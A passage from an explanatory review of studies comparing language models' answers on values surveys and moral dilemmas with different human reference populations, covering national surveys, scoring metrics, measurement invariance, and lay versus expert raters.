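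GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that includes Canada, Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. They were farthest from those of Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. But when Atari and colleagues reduced the answers to their main statistical dimensions, GPT was an outlier on the third and fourth, so even the closest countries did not match it in every respect.

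The study's best-known number is a correlation of −0.70 between a nation's resemblance to GPT and its cultural distance from the United States. It takes two steps to compute:

resemblance(nation) = correlation, across all questions, between the nation's average answers and GPT's

r = correlation, across nations, between resemblance(nation) and distance(nation, United States)

The second step covers the 49 nations with a value on a published scale of cultural distance. A rank correlation gave almost the same result (−0.72), and the relationship also held when the team accounted for similarities between neighbouring countries.

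Squaring −0.70 gives 0.49, so distance from the United States accounts for about half of the variation between nations in resemblance to GPT. The correlation measures how consistently resemblance declines with distance, not how steeply. It could be −0.70 whether resemblance fell from 0.9 to 0.8 or from 0.9 to 0.1.

This comparison is also partly circular because the scale of cultural distance draws on answers to earlier rounds of the World Values Survey. If a model answers the survey much as Americans do, then nations that differ from Americans on the survey will tend to differ from the model too. Measures from outside the survey avoid this problem. Resemblance to GPT correlated more strongly with two of them than with cultural distance: the United Nations' Human Development Index and the logarithm of GDP per person, both at 0.85. Its correlation with the share of people who use the internet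 was 0.69.

Atari and colleagues also gave GPT the triad task, which doesn't ask for opinions. Participants see three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and pick the two that belong together. People in WEIRD societies tend to pair things in the same category (hair and beard), while people elsewhere more often pair things that are used together (hair and shampoo). GPT's choices were closest to those of people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

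Because the study tested only one model, it could show that alignment scores depend on the reference nation, but not whether a different nation would have changed the ranking of models.

### Wealth, democracy and language

In 2025, *Whose Values Prevail?*, by Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, examined which of the five WEIRD characteristics matter by measuring each one separately for 64 countries and territories. The study used 47 World Values Survey questions on social values and stereotypes, and scored GPT-3.5 Instruct with the same Wasserstein distance that Santurkar and colleagues had used. Each characteristic on its own was associated with better alignment. When all five were entered into one regression, only wealth (−0.47) and being Western (−0.32) remained significant. A negative coefficient means a smaller distance from the model.

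Wealth's lead over Westernness is less certain than the coefficients make it look. Qi and colleagues coded Western countries as 1 and all others as −1, so the difference between Western and non-Western countries is twice the coefficient, or 0.64. An income difference of about 1.4 standard deviations has the same effect. Rich countries are also often Western, which makes the two effects hard to separate with 64 cases.

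Their grouping of countries supports the point about wealth more directly. GPT-3.5 Instruct matched two groups of countries relatively well. One contained the English-speaking countries and parts of Western Europe and Latin America, and the other the major East Asian societies and Russia. A developer who wants to show that a model works across cultures could therefore add Japanese and South Korean raters to an American sample and report good alignment with "Western and non-Western" populations, while still leaving out the countries the model matches worst.

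Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, reached a different conclusion about wealth. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, BLOOM and Qwen on the World Values Survey, ranked countries by similarity to each model, and compared that ranking with the countries' ranking on each WEIRD characteristic. For GPT-3.5, the rank correlation was 0.42 for democracy, 0.28 for being Western and only 0.17 for wealth. Democracy had the highest correlation for all five models. Qi and colleagues' statistical adjustment probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because wealth was already a clear predictor in their study before they adjusted for anything. The two teams used different questions and measures of similarity, and either difference could be responsible. The 0.85 that Atari and colleagues found for GDP supports a link with wealth, but all three studies tested models that are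 now old.

Zhou and colleagues also raised the problem that a better match with a population can be undesirable. When they asked GPT-3.5 whether it is justified for a man to beat his wife, it answered "never", as did 91% of New Zealanders but only 23% of people in Tajikistan. Few developers would want to raise their score with Tajikistan on this question. Zhou and colleagues argue that the less WEIRD models gave more answers that conflict with human rights, but their figures show no steady trade-off. They had GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM judge all the answers, including their own, by majority vote. By this count, 15.6% of BLOOM's answers violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, compared with 11.9% of GPT-4's. Qwen (14.0%) and GPT-3.5 (13.9%) were almost equal, although GPT-3.5 was the most WEIRD of the five models and Qwen one of the least.

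Researchers have mostly questioned the models in English, which might itself pull the answers towards those of English-speaking countries. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, therefore asked GPT-4o mini moral questions in the languages each country's respondents had used. For countries with several languages, they weighted the model's answers by the share of questionnaires completed in each. The answers varied between languages but still matched people in English-speaking and Western European countries best. The model condemned cheating, bribery and fare-dodging almost uniformly in every language, so differences between countries' scores on those questions come almost entirely from differences in people's answers.

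Using a language to represent a country also leaves open which population to compare the model with. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) asked models to imagine a survey of ten random people on a topic, in Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese, and counted the imagined answers in favour. They compared these shares with real survey answers from one country, from all countries that share the language, and from the whole world. The same Portuguese text can therefore score differently against Portugal, Brazil or the two combined. Among Google's Gemma models, those with better command of a language were also better aligned with its speakers, but among OpenAI's models this held only in English.

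The shares of people in favour of each topic correlated strongly between most of the countries in that study, typically at 0.7 to 0.95. One might conclude that the choice of country can hardly matter, but correlations leave more room than that. If a model correlates at a with one country, and that country correlates at b with a second, the model's correlation with the second country can lie anywhere in the range

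a·b ± √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.95, the range is 0.57 to 0.95. Two very similar countries could therefore give a model quite different scores.

### Thirty countries and fifteen characteristics

A national average can hide large differences between the people who live in a country. Santurkar and colleagues had examined such groups within the United States, using a set of opinion questions called OpinionQA. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, combined the two approaches and compared countries and social groups in one study. They used the European Social Survey of 2023–24, which covers 50,116 people aged 15 and over in 29 European countries and Israel. They chose it partly because models have probably seen the questions and published results of the World Values Survey during training. (The European survey has run since 2002, so models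 may have seen its older results too.)

The team selected 47 questions about values and opinions, on subjects such as trust, climate change, gender equality and personal priorities. They put each question to ten commercial models 20 times in English and took the most common answer. The ten include versions of GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral, with one Mistral model entered twice at different reasoning settings. The alignment score compares the model with each person separately:

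score(person, model) = average over questions of [1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / R]

R is the number of answer options. If a person's answer to a five-point question is 4 and the model's answer is 2, the score for that question is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. A group's score is the average of its members' scores.

Wightman and colleagues dropped eight question wordings from the main analysis that at least one model had never answered, many of them on controversial topics. On the remaining questions, scores over all respondents ranged from 0.581 to 0.745. The next table compares this range with the largest differences between groups of people, averaged over the ten models.

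| Comparison | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| Highest- and lowest-scoring model, all respondents | 0.164 |
| Sweden and Bulgaria, the best- and worst-matched countries | 0.0896 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
| People who feel most and least secure about household income | 0.0385 |
| Women and men | 0.0095 |

The models matched people with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs better than others. They also matched the non-religious better than the religious, and people interested in politics better than those with no interest. Wightman and colleagues suspect that much of the religious gap comes from the survey's questions about gay and lesbian people and gender equality, on which most models either refuse to answer or support equal rights. If so, a survey without those questions would probably show a smaller religious gap for the same models.

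The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria was larger than the gap produced by any characteristic. This could be because Sweden has more of the kinds of people whom models match well, such as graduates and the well-off. To test this, Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had approximately the same social mix as the whole sample. They estimated how likely each respondent was to live in their country, given 15 characteristics, and weighted the respondent by one divided by that probability. People whose characteristics are unusual for their country therefore count more. A probability of 0.5 gives a weight of 2, and a probability of 0.02 gives a weight of 50.

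The reweighting barely changed the differences between countries, which suggests that social mix does not explain most of them. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country scores fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294, and for DeepSeek V4 from 0.0231 to 0.0228. The largest relative drop, for Mistral Large, was about 15%. The method is less reliable for single countries. Israel's score moved from about 0.02 below the average to almost exactly the average when the team capped the weights of people with very low probabilities, but it stayed close to its original value when the team excluded those people instead. Some imbalance also remained, especially in religion.

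Country is still a weak guide to any one person's score. Country alone explained 7.3% of the variance in individual scores for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other models. This was at least as much as all 15 social characteristics explained together. But even for Opus 4.6, the remaining 72.2% of the variance is between people in the same country. The standard deviation within countries is therefore about 1.6 times the standard deviation between countries (the square root of 72.2/27.8). For Mistral Large, it is about 3.6 times.

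When Wightman and colleagues used only the 21 questions about basic personal values, such as the importance of tradition, success or helping others, country explained much less for the GPT and DeepSeek models and for Mistral Medium. The researchers suggest that questions on wider political topics partly reflect a country's political climate and media. Whether to define a reference population by nationality or social position therefore depends on what researchers mean by values.

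### How much each country counts

The European Social Survey provides two kinds of weights. One corrects the sample within each country, and the other makes each country count in proportion to its population. Wightman and colleagues used only the first so that large countries would not dominate the results.

This is a reasonable decision, but it defines a reference population in which each country counts roughly in proportion to the number of people interviewed there. Italy, with 2,865 respondents, counts about four times as much as Cyprus, with 685. Greece (2,757) counts for more than Germany (2,420), although Germany has about eight times as many inhabitants. The overall score therefore doesn't describe the average resident of the 30 countries, which would require population weights, or the average country, which would require equal weights for every country.

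A weighted average of country scores always lies between the lowest and the highest, so changing the weights could never move the ten-model average by more than 0.0896, the gap between Bulgaria and Sweden. Any plausible set of weights would move it far less. A small change could still matter when two models have similar scores. Mistral Large leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.708 to 0.703, and weights that favoured the countries where Opus does relatively well could reverse their order even if the models' answers stayed the same.

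### Level and ranking

Wightman and colleagues report that groups deviate from the average in similar ways across the ten models. This suggests that changing the group mostly raises or lowers all the models' scores together and leaves their ranking unchanged. The paper's results for individual models can be used to partly check this.

| Model | Score, all respondents | Standard deviation of country scores |
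|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.745 | 0.0205 |
| Mistral Large | 0.708 | 0.0168 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.703 | 0.0315 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.699 | 0.0261 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.611 | 0.0234 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.608 | 0.0231 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.591 | 0.0247 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, high reasoning | 0.584 | 0.0295 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.581 | 0.0249 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, medium reasoning | 0.581 | 0.0296 |

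The models fall into a group of four at about 0.70 or above and a group of six at about 0.61 or below. The gap between the groups, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 down to DeepSeek V3, is 0.089. Even if these two models' country scores were unrelated, their difference would have a standard deviation across countries of only about 0.035 (√(0.0261² + 0.0234²)), so DeepSeek V3 would overtake Sonnet only in a country where the difference fell 2.5 standard deviations below its average. The models' country patterns are in fact similar, which makes such a reversal even less likely.

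The order within the upper group is much less secure. Opus 4.6's country scores have a standard deviation of 0.0315, almost twice Mistral Large's 0.0168. The standard deviation of the difference between the two models' scores is at least the difference between these two figures, 0.0147, which is almost three times the gap of 0.005 between their overall scores. If the differences follow a bell curve, Opus 4.6 scores higher than Mistral Large in at least a third of the countries, despite its lower overall score.

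So the conjecture holds for large gaps between models and fails for small ones. The same is true of social groups. Some models matched the young better and others matched the old better, so a comparison of two similar models could depend on the respondents' age. Santurkar and colleagues' reversal between very conservative and very liberal Americans also involved fairly small gaps, of 0.041 in one direction and 0.023 in the other.

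Whether a model passes a fixed threshold depends more on the choice of country than its rank among other models does. Suppose a company calls a model "aligned" if it scores at least 0.70. Opus 4.6 passes when compared with all respondents, but it would score only about 0.67 in a country one standard deviation below the average. Comparing scores from different studies can mislead in a similar way. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria is about as large as that between Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3, so testing one model on Bulgarians and the other on Swedes could make the two look equal.

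The wide gap between the two groups of models need not reflect a difference in values either. Because the score compares the model with each person separately, answers near the middle of the scale do well. On a five-point question where people's answers are spread evenly, a model that always answers 3 scores 0.76 and one that always answers 1 scores 0.60. This difference is about as large as the whole range of scores across the ten models. Wightman and colleagues found a tendency towards middle answers in Mistral Large and in a Claude Opus model (their main text names Opus 4.7 and their appendix Opus 4.6). All three models are at the top of the table.

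To test whether the same tendency explained the differences between groups, the team scored an imaginary model that always picks the middle of the scale. Its scores across groups could not account for the main results, though the tendency might contribute to some of them. The team did not report a human agreement ceiling for each country, which would have helped show whether Swedes score higher than Bulgarians only because their typical answers are closer to the models' answers, or partly because Swedes agree more with one another.

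### Whether the questions mean the same everywhere

All of these comparisons assume that an answer of 4 means the same in Sweden as in Bulgaria. Survey researchers call this assumption measurement invariance. A simple model of how a person arrives at an answer is

answer = τ + λ × value + error

where "value" is how strongly the person holds the underlying value, λ is how much the answer rises when the value is stronger, and τ is the answer that people give at a value of zero. The weakest form of invariance, called configural, requires only that the same questions reflect the same underlying value in every country. Metric invariance requires λ to be equal as well, and scalar invariance also requires τ to be equal.

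Researchers need scalar invariance to compare countries' average answers, and alignment scores depend on the answers themselves. Suppose people in two countries hold their values equally strongly, but people in one habitually answer one step higher on a six-point scale. If the model's answers are lower than both countries' answers, its score for the higher-answering country will be 1/6, or 0.17, lower on every affected question. If this habit affected just over half of the questions, the gap would be as large as the one between Sweden and Bulgaria.

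The evidence on whether the surveys meet this standard is mixed. Wightman and colleagues cite Alemán and Woods (2016), who warned that the value scales of the World Values Survey lack even configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. For the 21 personal-value questions of the European Social Survey, they cite two studies, from 2008 and 2011, with better results, including metric invariance. These results partly support comparing European countries, but they don't cover the other 26 questions, and metric invariance is not enough for comparing averages. The respondents also answered in their own languages, while the models answered in English.

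This weakness also applies to the finding of Atari and colleagues. If questions written for Western democracies work less well elsewhere, answers from distant countries will contain more noise and differences of interpretation. Their correlation with the model's answers would then fall, even if the model were equally close to the values of people everywhere. The decline with distance is probably too strong for this alone to explain, and the triad task supports the same conclusion without relying on opinion questions. But part of the −0.70 may reflect the questionnaire rather than the model.

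### The metric and the prompt

Researchers can get different scores from the same model even when the questions and countries are fixed. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) tested how much the method matters by asking four small open models (LLaMA 3, Mistral 2, EuroLLM and Qwen 2.5) 143 questions from the World Values Survey in English, German and Czech. The study compared the models' answers with those of people in the United States, Britain, Czechia, Germany, Iran and China.

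Libovický varied the prompt, which asked for either a bare number or an explanation followed by a number, and the decoding method. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next word, while sampling draws words at random according to their probabilities. When Mistral 2 explained its answers, its mean squared difference from Americans was 0.022 with sampling and 0.188 with greedy decoding. The difference between Americans and Britons was 0.009, and that between Americans and Iranians was 0.046. Changing the decoding method therefore moved the model from a fairly close match with Americans to about four times the distance between Americans and Iranians.

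The choice of metric also mattered. The mean squared difference compares only average answers, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common metric, compares the full distributions and heavily penalizes a model that almost never picks an option many people choose. The two metrics had a correlation of 0.465 over all settings, which Libovický calls weak in the abstract and moderate in the results. For individual models, the correlation ranged from 0.276 for LLaMA 3 to 0.832 for Mistral 2.

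Whether a ranking reversal appears can depend on these choices. The next table gives Libovický's mean squared differences for sampled answers to English prompts that asked for only a number. Lower values mean a closer match.

| Reference population | LLaMA 3 | Mistral 2 | EuroLLM | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.073 | 0.041 | 0.059 | 0.074 |
| Germany | 0.073 | 0.051 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
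| China | 0.083 | 0.056 | 0.055 | 0.065 |
| Iran | 0.090 | 0.072 | 0.045 | 0.076 |

Mistral 2 is closest to Americans and Germans, while EuroLLM, a model built for European languages, is clearly closest to Iranians. The two models are practically tied for China. But with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, EuroLLM is closer than Mistral 2 to both Americans (0.72 versus 0.77) and Iranians (0.55 versus 1.41). If the models explain their answers first, Mistral 2 is closer to both by the mean squared difference. A researcher could report that the best model depends on the country, that EuroLLM is better for both the United States and Iran, or that Mistral 2 is. Libovický ran the comparison to test the metrics and does not claim to show which countries the models represent.

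Both metrics also treat each question separately, although people's answers to different questions are often correlated. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured how strongly the answers to every pair of questions correlate, among people and among repeated runs of a model, and then computed the distance between the resulting patterns. Between any two of the six countries, this distance was 0.64 to 0.95. Between Mistral 2 and Americans, it was 1.62, even in the setting where the model's average answers were closest to theirs. The model's answers were much more strongly correlated with one another than people's were, so it matched Americans' average answers well without reproducing the correlations among their opinions.

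Libovický recommends prompts that ask for an explanation, several metrics, and at least 100 sampled answers per question. Most of the earlier studies listed in the paper used between one and ten answers.

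## Lay raters and experts: two standards for moral judgment

National surveys and the Moral Machine use the answers of ordinary people as the standard. Researchers can ask experts instead, and a model that does well by one standard may do badly by the other.

### The German rule on age

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed a commission of fourteen people to write ethical rules for automated driving. A former constitutional judge chaired it, and its members included law professors, a business ethicist, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. In its report, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) strictly prohibited cars from distinguishing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable.

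The Moral Machine's visitors strongly preferred to save the young, with a worldwide effect of 0.49. A model that ignores age has an effect of 0, so it follows the commission's rule exactly but differs from the visitors' preference by 0.49. A model that matches the visitors breaks the rule. The choice of standard can also reverse the ranking of two models. If one model has an effect of 0.6 and another 0.1, the first is closer to the visitors and the second is closer to the commission. But if the effects are 0.9 and 0.2, the second model is closer to both.

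The commission favored people over animals more strictly than the public did. Its rules require cars to accept harm to animals if this prevents injury to people, so a model that complies always saves humans over pets and has an effect of 1, compared with about 0.6 for the visitors.

The commission gave no clear standard for weighing the number of victims. It refused to "offset" lives against one another, but it said that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable because, like compulsory vaccination, this can lower everybody's risk equally before anyone knows who will be hurt. Its members could not reach a full consensus on cases in which several people are already in imminent danger. A researcher using the commission as a reference population would therefore have to leave out one of the visitors' three strongest preferences or invent the experts' answer.

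Part of the conflict over age may come from the website's forced choice, since most of Bigman and Gray's participants agreed with the commission when they could choose equal treatment. The commission also drew on a German Constitutional Court judgment that forbids sacrificing innocent people to save others, so experts from another legal tradition might have written a different rule.

### A correlation of 0.95

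Most studies of how well language models handle moral questions use only one kind of rater, usually laypeople. An early and influential example, *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 short scenarios with average human ratings from five published papers. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a waiter to saving someone from being hit by a car. The model was first given 16 other rated scenarios as examples, and its ratings correlated at 0.95 with the human averages.

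The article doesn't say how the five papers recruited their participants or where those people lived. In one of the five datasets, the correlation exceeded 0.93 for every gender and age group, so changing the gender or age of the reference population would barely have affected the score. The team made no comparison with experts. It described its finding as "just one anecdote" and warned that language models are probably most accurate for Western English speakers.

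The press was less careful. Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023) reported that the model's responses "correlated 95% with human ones", which a reader could easily mistake for agreeing with people 95% of the time. The correlation would have been the same if the model had rated every scenario one point too harshly.

It also depends on how different the scenarios are from one another. Suppose that the model's rating is the average human rating plus a random error. If s is the standard deviation of the human averages across scenarios and e is the standard deviation of the error, then

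r = s / √(s² + e²)

and a correlation of 0.95 means that e is about a third of s. If the scenarios were only a third as spread out and the model made errors of the same size, the correlation would fall to about 0.71. Almost anyone can tell a rescue from an assault. People consult ethicists about cases that are much closer together, and a high correlation over a wide range of scenarios is weak evidence about those.

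The model's largest disagreements with people fit this explanation. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not. It also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Dillion and colleagues suggested that both cases involve competing intuitions.

They also noted that a language model tends to reduce many people's views to a single opinion. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026) partly addresses this by asking models to report standard deviations and the share of people who would give each response, which recovers more of the range of human judgments. This helps represent disagreement among laypeople, but it doesn't help decide whether laypeople are the right standard.

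### Laypeople as judges of moral reasoning

A computer passes a Turing test if judges can't tell its answers from a person's. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran a moral version with GPT-4 in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. They analysed responses from 286 American adults, each paid $3 and recruited through Prolific to resemble the national population on age, gender and ethnicity.

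Participants read ten pairs of short passages about why an act is or isn't wrong. The acts included robbing a man at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. A student had written one passage in each pair and GPT-4 the other, but participants didn't yet know that a computer was involved. For each pair, they chose the better passage on ten qualities or stated no preference.

GPT-4's passages did better on seven of the ten qualities, including intelligence, trustworthiness and fairness, but not on some others, such as compassion. Averaged over all the qualities, the median participant chose GPT-4's passage for 1.4 more of the ten pairs than the student's, a modest lead equivalent to about 5.7 pairs against 4.3 if nobody had been indifferent. Aharoni and colleagues call the effect large (|r| = 0.64), but this statistic mainly reflects how consistently participants leaned towards GPT-4. After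 learning that a computer had written one passage in each pair, 80% of participants identified the computer's passage more than half of the time, so GPT-4 failed the ordinary Turing test.

The title of Georgia State University's news item on the study, Head's *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments*, is much broader than the study's design supports. The research team made the comparison harder for GPT-4 by picking the best of 68 students' answers, but the "humans" were still undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course, and the judges were members of the public.

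GPT-4's advantage may have come from style rather than moral quality, as a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues. Aharoni and colleagues had limited the length of GPT-4's answers, but the answers still averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students'. When participants later explained how the passages differed, 70% mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length.

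Dillion and three co-authors then compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in the *New York Times*. Their paper appeared in 2025 after circulating as a preprint. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* reported from the preprint that 900 people recruited online rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. In a separate study with 501 US adults, GPT-3.5's moral explanations also scored slightly higher than those of other participants.

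The Decoder announced that GPT-4o "outperforms human experts in moral reasoning". The study compared GPT-4o's advice with that of one human expert, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and online raters judged both. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told Scientific American that it was "wrongheaded" to treat the average judgment of crowdworkers as more reliable than Appiah's. He argued that a rater who reads quickly might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about at length.

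### Agreement and approval

Dillion and colleagues' correlation measures agreement, because people and the model judged the same scenarios separately, while the comparison with Appiah measures approval, because people read the advice and rated its quality. *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023) also measured approval, with 404 participants who each compared one ChatGPT answer with a columnist's.

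Suppose 40 out of 100 people would report a colleague for a minor fraud. A model advises reporting the colleague and explains its reasons well, and 70 of the same 100 people rate its advice as useful. Its agreement with the group is 40% and its approval is 70%. A company could describe either figure as alignment with human moral judgment. At a threshold of 50%, the model passes on approval and fails on agreement.

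Approval can exceed agreement because people appreciate advice they wouldn't have thought of, or because a fluent answer changes their minds as they read. It can also fall below agreement if the model gives a popular verdict but explains it badly. Aharoni and colleagues asked participants which passage they agreed with, but only after they had read both. In the robbery example, both passages call the act wrong, so a preference for one can't be based on its verdict.

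Two people can reach the same verdict for different reasons, so measuring agreement can miss differences in moral reasoning. The leading models that Machidon and colleagues tested usually matched the annotators' majority label, but models and annotators gave different moral grounds. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and criticized the field's focus on whether models match human judgments in carefully chosen scenarios. They doubt that such tests measure the moral reasoning a model needs in real use.

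Scoring the reasoning itself requires a standard for good reasoning, and researchers have turned to philosophers to write one. One evaluation used 1,000 dilemmas with detailed marking rubrics by professional philosophers. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) revisits that evaluation and reaches a much more favourable conclusion, arguing that earlier papers overstated the models' weaknesses. Using an expert-written standard therefore didn't settle how well the models reason.

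### Three panels on the same advice

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared experts and laypeople directly. They had GPT-4 answer twenty dilemmas from Appiah's column, after showing it one example of his writing so that the styles would match. In autumn 2023, 17 experts (academics and clergy), 69 business students at the Wharton School and 100 Prolific workers judged the advice without knowing who had written it. Some judges rated single pieces of advice. The others, including 11 of the experts, saw both answers to a dilemma and chose the more useful one.

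| Panel | Choices for GPT-4's advice | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific workers | 59.6% | 53–67% |
| Experts | 55.5% | 34–75% |
| Business students | 51.3% | 43–60% |

The intervals come from converting the paper's regression results into percentages. If we require the interval to lie above 50% before saying that people prefer GPT-4's advice to Appiah's, we can say so for the Prolific workers but not for the other two panels.

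Eleven experts made the choices, and only six rated advice on its own. The experts' interval is so wide that they might like GPT-4's advice more than the Prolific workers do, or clearly prefer Appiah's. The data therefore don't show that experts are harder to please, and they can't support Meincke and colleagues' conclusion that experts judge the two kinds of advice equally valuable.

Meincke and colleagues recruited only Prolific workers for a larger, preregistered second study, because their remaining questions concerned "judgments of humans in general". When participants didn't know the source, GPT-4's share was 53.7%, down from 59.6% among the Prolific workers in the first study. This drop of about six points on a single platform is larger than the four-point gap between Prolific workers and experts in the first study.

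Disclosing the source reduced GPT-4's share to 46.8%, so the majority now favoured Appiah, which had not happened with any change of panel. When other participants chose between a human expert and ChatGPT before seeing any advice, they picked ChatGPT only 27.4% of the time. That question was also worded differently, so the low figure doesn't isolate the effect of reading the advice.

According to Knowledge at Wharton, Appiah attributed the AI's success to its persuasiveness and its ability to find a "cultural average". If he is right, a broad panel of laypeople will tend to approve of the AI's advice partly because it is close to what most people in their culture already think, whether or not an ethicist would find the advice sound.

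### Comparisons from medicine and safety

Direct comparisons of raters with different expertise are easier to find outside ethics. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 70 real questions about medicines. A beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert judged the same answers, and each preferred the physicians' answers in at least 97% of cases. But the beginner found factual errors in 46% of ChatGPT's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, was 0.943 for the preference and 0.486 for the errors. The choice of evaluator barely affected the ranking but greatly changed ChatGPT's measured error rate.

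How closely the public's safety ratings match those of experts depends on which members of the public take part. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) compared expert and crowd ratings of prompts paired with images. Gen-Z raters seemed least aligned with the experts on violence. Women considered several pairs violent that men or experts did not. Groups differed even on pairs that all the experts called unsafe, with young Black women giving roughly the same ratings as the experts and young East Asian men giving lower ones.

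Expert ratings can also differ by profession. In *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment* (2020), science experts gave news articles the lowest average credibility scores and journalism experts the highest, with students and paid online workers in between. Replacing the crowd with experts would therefore have lowered or raised the average score, depending on which experts were used.

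Researchers sometimes treat themselves as the experts. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether AI assistants support their users' control over their own decisions. For this benchmark, 468 Prolific workers assessed 900 responses. OpenAI's o3 model, the automatic judge, agreed better with the workers' average (an alpha of 0.583) than a typical worker did with the average of the others (0.320). When the researchers reviewed cases where o3 and the workers disagreed, they tended to side with o3, and suggested that the workers may have lacked knowledge or time. That may be true, but the researchers had designed the benchmark themselves, so they probably understood its criteria much as the judge's instructions described them.

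### Whether experts form a single standard

The argument for experts is strongest when a moral judgment depends on facts that most people don't know. A layperson may find a chatbot's reply to a suicidal user warm and sensible, while a clinician may notice that it omits any question about immediate danger. Training should also make experts more consistent, and some evidence supports this. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77.

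Other clinicians have agreed much less. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), which describes an earlier stage of the same project, reports that clinicians rated the same conversation differently 57% of the time. The two figures use different measures, so they don't show exactly how much agreement improved. The ten clinicians who helped with *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a safety test for conversations with adolescents, also found it hard to agree on the right balance between approaches to safety.

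*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) examined why three psychiatrists disagreed when they used a shared rubric to rate 360 model responses to mental health questions. They disagreed least about ADHD and most about suicide and self-harm, where one might expect the clearest professional rules. Their disagreements were systematic. In interviews, each described a coherent clinical philosophy that explained their ratings, and these philosophies differed on questions such as how directive a model should be. Averaging their scores could produce a standard that matches none of the three.

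Using ethicists as the standard raises the same problem. MedEthEx, an early program for advice on medical ethics, learned from a professional ethicist's answers to training cases. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains that the program needed a definitive answer for each case, so it couldn't learn from two trainers who disagreed. But medical ethicists disagree about individual cases, general principles and whole ethical frameworks, so a model trained or scored on one ethicist's answers is aligned with that ethicist and may not be aligned with others.

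Even a single expert's answers may be unstable. In experiments by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman, professional philosophers judged moral cases differently depending on the order in which they considered them. Researchers who use philosophers as a standard should therefore vary the order of the cases, as they would with any other participants.

High agreement among raters isn't always a sign of expertise. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) distinguishes crowd raters, who report their own perceptions, from trained raters, who strictly follow guidelines. If trained raters agree, this may only show that the guidelines are clear. The values in their labels come largely from whoever wrote the guidelines, so readers need to know who that was.

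### Knowledge and mandate

The public has a claim to set the standard even if it is badly informed, because people have to live with AI systems and because a statement about "human values" is about what people value. A random sample of the population can support such a statement even if many of its members know little about the issues, while a panel of 11 academics and clergy can't, however good its judgment is.

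This claim is weaker for the samples that researchers use. Prolific workers are laypeople, but nobody chose them to represent the public, and they often judge an answer in seconds. Meincke and colleagues discarded 16 responses from Prolific workers, 46 from business students and none from experts because they came less than 20 seconds after the dilemma appeared. Crowdworkers' ratings can therefore lack both an expert's care and the legitimacy of a public decision.

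The appropriate standard depends on the claim. Clinicians' judgments are more relevant than laypeople's approval to the claim "this chatbot responds safely to suicidal users". Testing "this chatbot shares its users' values" requires the users' own judgments, and an ethicist's approval is irrelevant. It is harder to choose a standard for "this chatbot gives good moral advice", because philosophers disagree about whether anyone is an expert on that, and Appiah's readers can reasonably reject his advice without making a factual mistake.

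Experts can get a mandate from a public body, as the German commission did from the transport minister. In August 2017, the federal government adopted an action plan to implement the commission's rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. This gives the commission's ban on distinctions by age a political authority in Germany that the judgments of the Moral Machine's visitors or a panel of clinicians hired by a developer lack. The ban has no such authority in other countries, and executives from two carmakers helped write it.

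## Who rates the chatbot: panels that change model rankings and safety labels

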